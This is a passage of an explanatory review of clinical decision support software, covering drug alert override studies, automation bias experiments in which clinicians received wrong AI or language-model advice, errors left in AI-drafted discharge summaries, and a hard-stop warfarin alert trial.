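Two studies in the same six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital followed patients after an override. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined alerts for doses at least 5% above the maximum in a commercial drug database. Prescribers overrode 93% of the 1,525 alerts. Reviewers looked for adverse drug events (injuries caused by a drug) in patients who received the flagged dose.

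| Reviewers' verdict on the override | Overrides | Drug given | Adverse events | Events per 100 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 1,259 | 791 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Inappropriate | 159 | 20 | 1 | 5.0 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that inappropriate overrides carried four times the risk, but their rate of 5.0 per 100 comes from a single patient, who became confused on an antibiotic dose too high for their injured kidneys. If the risk had been the same in both groups, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of at least one event among the 20, which does not fit the paper's claim that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. When all overrides are counted, the rate was slightly lower after inappropriate ones (0.6 per 100) than after appropriate ones (0.8).

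Only 20 of the study's 159 inappropriate orders led to a dose. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught many of the rest after the alert was overridden.

The second study gives better evidence of harm. It covered 2,448 overrides of five types of alert, and Poly and colleagues report the results by type. The last two columns give adverse events per 100 overrides, counting only overrides after which the patient received the drug.

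| Alert | Override rate | Overrides reviewed | Appropriate | Events after appropriate overrides | Events after inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 83.6% | 277 | 83.4% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Interaction | 91.9% | 1,806 | 82.0% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 41 | 43.9% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 21 | 14.3% | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 303 | 87.5% | 0 | 30.8 |
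| All five | 88.5% | 2,448 | 81.6% | 2.7 | 16.5 |

The odds of an adverse event were about six times higher after an inappropriate override, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness. Overrides of alerts for older patients had the lowest share judged appropriate, 14.3%, but there were only 21 of them because prescribers accepted nearly all of these alerts. The dose figure is based on only 41 overrides, whereas 88.8% of the 1,418 overrides in the larger dose study were judged appropriate.

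Reviewers considered only four of the 56 adverse events definitely due to the drug. Many of the others were a prolonged QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm but may cause no symptoms. One patient whose QT interval was already long had a cardiac arrest after an overridden interaction alert and died days later. Reviewers judged the drugs a possible cause.

Based on the published rates, roughly 43 of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides, because these were far more common than inappropriate ones. Most of the events would still have happened if every inappropriate override had been prevented. Doctors sometimes have good reason to accept a risk, and some patients are then harmed.

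### Why studies of kidney alerts disagree

Reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides in that study appropriate, compared with 2.2% in Nanji and colleagues' study and 29.4% in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which reviewed 300 overrides drawn mostly from frequent overriders. AHRQ PSNet's *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides* (2021) summarises a study in which prescribers overrode every one of about 42,000 kidney alerts in a year. Reviewers found that nearly all the alerts they sampled were inappropriate.

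A software change at the Brigham explains part of the disagreement. Until 2015, its intensive care units used the hospital's own record system, in which staff had spent years making alerts more specific. The hospital then moved to a commercial system without that tailoring, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Poly and colleagues report that override rates rose from 46% to 84% for allergy alerts, from 56% to 92% for drug interactions and from 74% to 97% for kidney function.

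Reviewers judged 87.5% of the newer kidney alert overrides appropriate, up from 27%, so doctors had not necessarily become more careless. Half of the newer overrides were for potassium, magnesium and similar supplements, for which the old system gave no kidney alert. The comparison is imperfect because the new system also showed alerts later in ordering and the studies sampled different alerts. Unlike the override rate for kidney alerts, the rate for alerts for older patients fell, from 87% to 2%.

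### Evidence on alert fatigue

Researchers connect alert fatigue with heavy workloads, repetition and low specificity. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites work by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose. Légat and colleagues describe two studies in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose, from 69% to 81% between 2001 and 2006 in one and from 83% to 88% between 2004 and 2013 in the other. Fatigue or a decline in alert quality could explain these increases.

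*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), the largest recent study of allergy alerts, analysed 101,492 alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. The alerts were repetitive, averaging 11 for each of 9,111 patients, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Specificity was also low, as the prescribed drug was the one on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of alerts. The rest fired because the prescribed drug belonged to the same class as the listed drug or to a related group.

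Allergy lists contain errors. Légat and colleagues note that clinicians sometimes mistake a drug's side effect for an allergy and record it as one. They also describe patients whose skin tests had ruled out penicillin allergy. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had the allergy put back on their records without good reason.

Doctors in Alabama overrode 98.5% of alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction and 98.9% of the others. Low specificity would justify many of these overrides, but attentive doctors should still have treated the more dangerous alerts differently. The rate was 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. This resembles Hospital C, although errors in the allergy lists could also blur differences between these groups of alerts. Physicians told the researchers informally that they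 often expect a false alert and choose a meaningless reason to dismiss it.

### Removing alerts and ranking them by severity

Hospitals can switch off alerts that doctors nearly always override with good reason. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where prescribers saw an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were judged clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and prescribers accepted the new ones more readily. The review does not report patient outcomes.

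In the study of high doses, reviewers judged 426 of 429 overrides for continuous infusions appropriate, so removing those alerts would eliminate about 30% of the overridden alerts but also three useful ones. Other alerts need to be fixed, such as one about suicidal thoughts, described by Al Wahsh and colleagues, that relied on old diagnoses in the problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission.

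Masud and colleagues propose suppressing allergy alerts for drugs the patient has already received, and estimate that this could remove 52% to 70% of allergy alerts. The lower figure counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The higher figure adds patients who received it only before then, and one of those earlier doses may have caused the allergic reaction. Even a later dose does not prove that the patient tolerates the drug, because the study counted doses and not reactions to them. Poly and colleagues cite a patient who developed a rash after a doctor overrode a vancomycin alert because the patient had tolerated the drug before.

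Poly and colleagues also recommend ranking alerts, so that only those about the most serious dangers interrupt or block the prescriber. They give no figures for how ranking affects override rates or patients. In one study they reviewed, prescribers overrode 96% of major interaction alerts and 95.6% of all interaction alerts, which suggests that a warning's severity may not be enough to prevent overrides. Ranking may need to limit what the prescriber can do, as the hard stops tested in trials did.

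### Tailoring alerts and asking for a reason

More specific alerts can produce a very different pattern of overrides. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients with gene variants that slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had previously taken a drug of this type, but only 4% of the rest (37 of 949).

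These prescribers were evidently using information about the patient, whereas those in Alabama overrode allergy alerts at the same rate whether or not the patient had used the drug before. The hospitals and alerts differed, so tailoring may not explain all of the difference. The figures also don't show whether patients had fewer side effects.

The evidence for asking prescribers to give a reason is weaker. The Alabama system offered a list of reasons, and prescribers still overrode nearly all alerts. The most common choice, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". The published table has nine reasons, but none is that the patient had tolerated the drug, although 70% of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had received before. An incomplete list can therefore keep a doctor's real reason out of the record.

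Many prescribers skip the reason for an override when it is optional, and those at the Brigham gave one for 23% of the high-dose overrides. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that the most common reason for overriding an interaction alert was that the doctor would monitor the patient (33%). A hospital could make this monitoring easier by having the software offer the relevant blood test as soon as the doctor selects that reason.

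Override reasons are more useful for finding bad alerts, as with the comments about cyclosporine eye drops. Prescribers marked only three of the Brigham's high-dose alerts "Inaccurate warning", and reviewers agreed with all three overrides.

### Training software on overrides

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose training decision support software on clinicians' overrides. They work at Altitude, a company that uses such software in chronic disease care. Their idea adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between possible answers. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else also makes a choice, and the patient's later health gives some evidence of whether that choice was good.

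Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different response. Their examples concern heart failure.

| Source of the override | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient says they have not been taking their medicine | Add the information to the software's inputs |
| Clinical judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because potassium is high | Change the recommendation |
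| Workload | The visit is too short to explain a new drug | Leave the override out of training |
| Local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the rule to the software |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug | Support the clinician |

Clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the reason from patterns. It gives each clinician a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The probability that a clinician prefers their own action *a* to the recommendation *r* is then:

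P(*a* preferred to *r*) = σ(β × [R(*a*) − R(*r*)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

R is the estimated value of an action for this patient, and σ converts the difference into a probability. The same β sets how much each clinician's choices count in training.

Suppose 50 clinicians receive a sound recommendation to start a heart failure drug. Fifteen experienced ones accept it, and 35 override it because they have never prescribed the drug. With equal weights, the overrides outweigh the acceptances by 35 to 15, and the software learns to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. If β₀ is 0.1, β₁ is 1 and the scores are 0.9 for the experienced group and 0.2 for the others, the weights are 1.0 and 0.3, and the weighted vote favors acceptance by 15 to 10.5. But if the software scored the less experienced group at 0.4, the vote would favor the overrides again, by 17.5 to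 15.

The result therefore depends on the scores, which the software calculates partly from how well its own estimates predict each clinician's decisions. A doctor who correctly rejects bad advice may receive a low score, and the software will then give that doctor's objections less weight. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patient outcomes. They accept that this check requires careful causal analysis, since patients whose clinicians override advice may differ from other patients. They had not yet published a test of their method.

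The software could also learn clinicians' mistakes. If the highest-scoring doctors share a bad habit, giving them more weight reinforces it. A clinician who accepts nearly everything without thinking appears to endorse the current advice. Once the software stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the log contains no further evidence that dropping it was wrong. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing dropped recommendations again and comparing the software's advice with guidelines.

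The method was designed for long-term care, where clinicians see the same patients repeatedly, and not for drug alerts. The distinction matters because prescribers in the Alabama log overrode 98.5% of warnings about life-threatening allergic reactions, and software that learned from that log without outside checks could learn to stop showing them.

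## Experiments in which clinicians are given wrong advice

An experiment can show whether a doctor who followed wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it, because the researchers know the right answer to each case and decide who sees which advice. An alert log can record only that the doctor followed the advice.

In the standard design, clinicians judge some cases alone, some with correct advice and some with deliberately wrong advice. Suppose they get these results:

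| Advice | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Correct | 85% |
| Wrong | 55% |

The fall from 75% to 55% measures errors of commission, one form of automation bias. An experiment measuring errors of omission would need software that fails to flag a problem clinicians would have found on their own. The experiments below mostly concern errors of commission.

These results also show how accurate the software must be to help. Correct advice adds 10 percentage points and wrong advice costs 20, so the two effects cancel out when a third of the advice is wrong. In general, advice raises average accuracy if the share that is wrong is below:

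gain from correct advice ÷ (gain from correct advice + loss from wrong advice)

Some experiments leave out the group without advice and compare wrong advice with correct advice. Here that comparison would give a difference of 30 points, but 10 of those points would come from losing the benefit of correct advice, not from automation bias.

Researchers had documented that wrong advice can mislead clinicians even before language models became common. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports experiments in which 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians diagnosed cases with a system that gave correct and incorrect advice. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with advice labelled as from an AI system or a human expert, and wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy under both labels. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with a systematically biased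 model. The clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and the researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

### Pathologists and a tumour-counting program

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with a program's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

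The wrong advice came from a working program, not from errors planted by the researchers. The program was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from different collections than its training data.

An estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. A common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, and if a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that threshold, the laboratory may run the test on too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. A case counted as automation bias if the expert's first estimate, made alone, was correct, but the program's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both wrong. For example, if the true figure was 18% and an expert's estimate went from 20% to 30% after the program gave 40%, the case would count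 as automation bias.

Experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice from the program in 38 of the 560 estimates made with its help, or 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. But the 560 include cases in which the program was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the rate must be higher among cases in which an expert who was right received wrong advice. If there were 100 such cases, for example, the rate would be 38%.

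In another 29 cases, the program was right and an expert who had been wrong when working alone switched to the correct side of the line that determines what the laboratory does. By this measure, the program did slightly more harm than good. But average error can fall even when more estimates end up on the wrong side of the line, and the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used the program. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

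Some of the 38 reversals may not have been caused by the program. People often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, especially near 25%. No group repeated the task without the program, so the number of reversals to expect from this inconsistency alone is unknown.

### What time pressure changed

Reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each. The researchers also measured how far the experts moved towards the program's estimate:

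reliance = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|second estimate − program's estimate| + |second estimate − first estimate|)

A score of 0 means the expert ignored the program, and 1 means the expert adopted its figure. The expert in the example above moved from 20% to 30% when the program's figure was 40%, which gives 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
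| Reversals | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the reversed cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance on the program | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The increase in reliance was statistically significant. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence on severity is weak because each average covers only 19 widely varying cases, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

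Relying on advice is also not a bias in itself, because someone who receives an independent and equally good estimate should generally move about halfway towards it. The experts did roughly that. More worryingly, they also moved towards the program's estimate when it was poor, although not as far.

### Wrong labels that outlasted the evidence

The pathologists never learned which estimates were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments testing whether physicians would stop trusting wrong advice once they saw its results. The experiments had 105 and 118 participants, recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. All said they were practising doctors, but nobody checked their medical registration.

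Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician chose whether to give the drug to each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The researchers had deliberately made the labels unrelated to how patients responded. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it.

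At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Drug | AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
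| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician in that group.

The physicians' choices also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. Lack of evidence is a weaker excuse in the second experiment, in which the average physician left 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

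The label explains the gap of about 20 points between the two groups' ratings, but not the whole overestimate of the useless drug. People often believe a treatment works when most patients would recover without it, and no group in these experiments treated patients without labels. The researchers collected the physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability only in the first experiment, and those ratings did not predict how far the physicians followed it.

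Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer. The disease was unfamiliar, they knew nothing about how the AI worked, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications. With a real disease, the physicians could have used their knowledge to question the labels. But in practice they would wait weeks or months to learn how patients fared, and would rarely see 60 similar cases in a row.

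### Faulty diagnoses from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians had access to unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, these cases were to appear in random order with the rest.

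Physicians in the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% in the group with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the group with flawed suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

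The average covers all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three flawed ones, the loss on those was about 28 points. But both groups had ChatGPT, so this figure includes both the harm from the errors and the benefit that the second group missed. The trial does not show how the physicians would have scored without ChatGPT.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied an AI assistant's errors without planting them. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose cases were chosen to be hard to diagnose. The assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without having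 seen its suggestion.

| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Doctor agreed with the assistant when it was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% |

Doctors reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time when they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden. They presumably made the same error without seeing the suggestion because the misleading symptoms affected both them and the assistant. The difference of 17 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of automation bias than the 55.8%, although it was not statistically significant. Showing the suggestions also made consultations 10.7% longer.

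The comparison of accuracy favours the assistant because neither group of doctors could use the reference books, websites and other aids available in ordinary practice. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Errors left in emergency discharge documents

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial with real patients. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their documents assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. By this account, the model made the errors while drafting, researchers did not plant them, and clinicians had the chance to correct them before signing.

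| Error in the draft | Number | Removed or corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts instead of just signing them, but 20 of the 44 errors remained. A hospital that tracked only the number of edits would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The difference between the two kinds of error may arise because an added symptom can clash with what the clinician remembers about the child, while a wrong expansion can look like an ordinary medical phrase. For instance, a draft might expand "RTI" to "road traffic injury" when the clinician meant "respiratory tract infection". That mistake would be obvious in a child with a cough, but many abbreviations have two meanings that both suit the patient. The clinician then has to check the original note to catch the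 error, which takes some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

No discrepancy in the final medical records was rated as seriously consequential. But the trial included only 58 AI-drafted documents, so the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%. Families in both groups understood the discharge information about equally well. The trial did not follow the children's health after discharge.

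Physicians who edit AI drafts can also remove useful material. In a 2025 Korean experiment summarised in JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 cases. Notes they wrote from an AI draft scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, higher than notes they wrote without AI (4.03) but lower than the unedited drafts (4.34). The physicians may have deleted some correct information along with the errors, or information they thought the patient did not need.

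### Explanations

Many developers propose that software explain its advice so that clinicians can spot faulty reasoning. In the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy under biased advice was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The pathologists also saw an explanation of the program's estimate, with example images and marks on the cells it had detected, but the reversals still occurred.

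Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In an experiment with medical students, explanations increased diagnostic accuracy when the advice was correct and reduced it by about as much when the advice was wrong. If software is right nine times out of ten, explanations with these effects would raise average accuracy, but clinicians would catch fewer of the software's errors.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI skin tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Wrong explanations still influenced participants with clinical training, but much less than they influenced the others.

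An explanation is most useful when it includes a fact that the clinician can check quickly. "Recommended because the patient weighs 80 kg" lets a nurse notice the error if the patient is a small child. A fluent paragraph about why the symptoms fit pneumonia presents an argument for the diagnosis but may not give the clinician a way to test it.

### Confidence ratings

Software can also show how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

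Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the clearest benefit of any safeguard in these experiments. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The score also combines cases with correct and wrong suggestions, so it does not show whether low ratings led some physicians to reject correct suggestions.

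The ratings may have worked well because the errors were planted. ChatGPT had not made those mistakes itself, so three other models had a good chance of noticing them. When a model errs because the case is misleading or its training data contain a common misconception, other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light. Testing the ratings on errors that models make on their own would show how much protection they provide against such errors.

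In experiments on a classification task, people followed an AI's wrong suggestions less often when researchers stressed its risk of error than when they described the same performance by stressing its accuracy. A general warning about errors also helped, but people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who had neither.

Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to when they should check a program's advice. The pathologists rated their confidence at an average of 3.6 out of 5 when they used the program, compared with 3.3 when they worked alone. Higher confidence in the second round was associated with greater reliance on the program.

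### Deciding before seeing the advice

Clinicians who record their own judgement first can compare it with the software's advice. This should help most with errors of omission, because they look for problems before they can take the lack of an alert to mean there are none.

Deciding first does not prevent people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners estimated cancer risk, saw an algorithm's estimate, and then moved their own an average of 54% of the way towards it. The pathologists had also judged every image alone, but this was two weeks before they saw the program's estimate, and they may not have remembered their answers.

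The method also does not seem to make physicians reject help. In one experiment, physicians answered clinical questions, read GPT-4's responses and then answered again. Their scores rose by about 18 percentage points.

These results do not show whether deciding first reduces automation bias, because none of the studies compared clinicians who decided first with clinicians who saw the same advice from the start. Vinas and colleagues showed the AI's label before each decision, which they describe as the most common arrangement in practice, and did not test showing it afterwards. In the Spanish consultations, the suggestions changed continuously as the doctor and patient talked, so the doctor had no separate moment to decide first.

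Assessing a case before seeing the AI's output takes the time of a full unaided assessment. That may be acceptable for a scan that a radiologist would read anyway, but it makes little sense for a discharge document, since a clinician who has already written one doesn't need the AI draft. A quicker option would be to note the diagnosis, the drugs and the follow-up plan before reading the draft, then compare them with it.

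### Training

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers. They still scored 14 points lower when the suggestions contained errors. Nobody can tell whether the course helped, because the trial included no untrained physicians.

Experience in the task may offer more protection. Each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under five years to over 15, was associated with 0.06 less reliance on the tumour-counting program. This amounts to a difference of about 0.18 between the lowest and highest levels, on a measure that averaged 0.51. The measure does not distinguish rejecting the program's wrong advice from ignoring its correct advice, so it does not show whether experienced pathologists are better at recognising its errors.

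Letting people experience wrong advice during training may work better than telling them about it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture with chatbot exercises, and notes that evidence on automation bias at this stage of training is limited. In the study by Vinas and colleagues, outcomes alone were not enough to make the physicians doubt the labels, so instructors running such exercises may need to point out each error and show how someone could have detected it.

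### A second reader

A second reader can check either the software or the clinician using it. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, researchers found that when the software was better than the person checking it, adding the human check significantly reduced performance compared with the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

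One reason, according to the magazine, is distrust. In about three-quarters of the studies on the subject, people tended to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and highly trained experts did so most. Reviewers who do this discard sound advice, as in the earlier invented example.

Human review can still be useful despite these averages. A program can be more accurate than doctors overall and still make a few dangerous errors that any doctor would recognise. The comparison also depends on a test in which doctors and software see the same information, whereas a doctor at the bedside may know something the software does not.

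None of the experiments above tested the second arrangement, in which another clinician checks the first one's work. A second reader who has seen the same wrong suggestion may add little, as with nurses' primed double-checks. A second reader who works without the software has to do a full extra assessment, so hospitals could reserve this check for decisions that are hard to undo, such as starting chemotherapy.

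The three language models in the confidence trial also acted as second readers. They are much cheaper than a clinician and do not get tired, but they were given the same written case as ChatGPT and cannot examine the patient.

### How closely the tasks resemble clinical work

The experiments differ in how closely they resemble clinical practice. Some were short paid tasks, like the one on Prolific. The pathologists were volunteers who did a routine part of their job on a screen, and the Spanish doctors were also unpaid. The discharge trial involved real patients, and the staff who took part were responsible for the documents.

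These experiments usually plant errors far more often than software makes them in practice. In the two ChatGPT trials, half the suggestions shown to physicians in the error groups were flawed. A clinician who notices one bad suggestion in the first few cases may become suspicious of the rest. Clinicians have less reason to be watchful in a hospital, where software may be right for days at a time. The experiments could therefore underestimate how often clinicians accept a rare error. This matters more as language models improve, because the remaining errors are rarer and may be harder to recognise.

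Other features of these experiments tend to make them overstate the harm that wrong advice does in practice. A physician reading a written case cannot examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague. No patient suffers if the answer is wrong, so a participant may put in less effort than a doctor would on a ward. In practice, a wrong decision must often pass other people before it reaches the patient. Most of the inappropriate high-dose orders at the Brigham, for example, never led to a dose.

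Time pressure is also hard to imitate. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel it because many cases are waiting, not because of a ten-second countdown. A countdown limits the time for each image. Pathologists with a long queue can spend longer on a difficult case by hurrying through others, but they also face tiredness and interruptions.

The size of an effect in these experiments therefore poorly predicts how often clinicians will follow wrong advice at work. Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to hold elsewhere. If clinicians who know the patient miss wrong abbreviations far more often than invented facts, other hospitals have good reason to check abbreviations separately, even if their own miss rates differ.

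Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors in software used to treat real patients, so studies in working clinics have to wait for errors to arise. These studies include research in Kenya in which clinicians sometimes adopted harmful advice. To count the errors that reviewers miss, researchers need to keep the software's original output and compare it with the final record, as in the discharge trial. Hospitals could do the same with a random sample of drafts each month, if the person comparing them also has the original notes.

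## Trials and reviews in working clinics and hospitals

Alert logs and experiments with planted errors show how clinicians respond to software, but not whether it helps patients. Researchers can test that by randomly assigning clinicians or patients in working hospitals to have an alert or go without it. Two such trials of rule-based alerts raised the possibility that a safeguard can harm patients.

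### A hard stop on two drugs

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and people who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that blocked orders for the combination. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

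HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes a hard-stop alert that blocked an antibiotic order unless the clinician phoned a pharmacist or stated that the drug was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immunity. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to this alert or to the hospitals' usual safeguard, a pharmacist's call to the prescriber about the risk.

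| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |
| Drug reordered within 10 minutes | 83 (43%) | 128 (86%) |

The hard stop was much better at making clinicians drop an order. But the trial counted every dropped order as a success, even if the patient needed both drugs. Four patients in the hard-stop group had clinically important delays in treatment. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a blog post about the full paper, describes the four cases. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, although infectious disease specialists had recommended it, and another never received it. The other two waited one and three days for warfarin. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months.

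Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". According to the blog post, the study did not evaluate patient outcomes, so it also cannot show how many bleeds the alert prevented.

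If clinicians had dropped orders at the same rate as after a pharmacist's call, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194. The hard stop therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders, but it also caused four known delays, or one for every 21 orders prevented. The benefit could outweigh the delays if many of the 85 patients would have bled. According to the blog post, doctors can give the two drugs together if they check the patient's INR often enough, which is easy in a hospital. Penn Medicine estimates that about 300 of its patients a year receive both, sometimes for good reason.

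The exemption for Pneumocystis covered only one of those reasons. Doctors who needed the combination for any other reason had to make a phone call, which a busy resident might put off. A hospital could reduce the risk of delay by releasing the first dose while a pharmacist reviews the order, if one dose is safe.

The ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that it would be unethical to give other clinicians only the pharmacist's call. It later approved the trial on condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm.

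Other alerts may have had similar side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that almost all the alerts it reviewed improved prescribing, and most studies that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. But it also cites a hospital where surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged doctors to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

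### Kidney alerts and deaths at two hospitals

An alert can change care without blocking anything. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up that only told clinicians a patient had acute kidney injury (AKI). It identified AKI from rises in creatinine over 48 hours or seven days, using criteria similar to two of the three in the NHS algorithm. Clinicians could click to add AKI to the problem list or open a menu of low-risk tests. Once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up did not reappear for that clinician for 48 hours.

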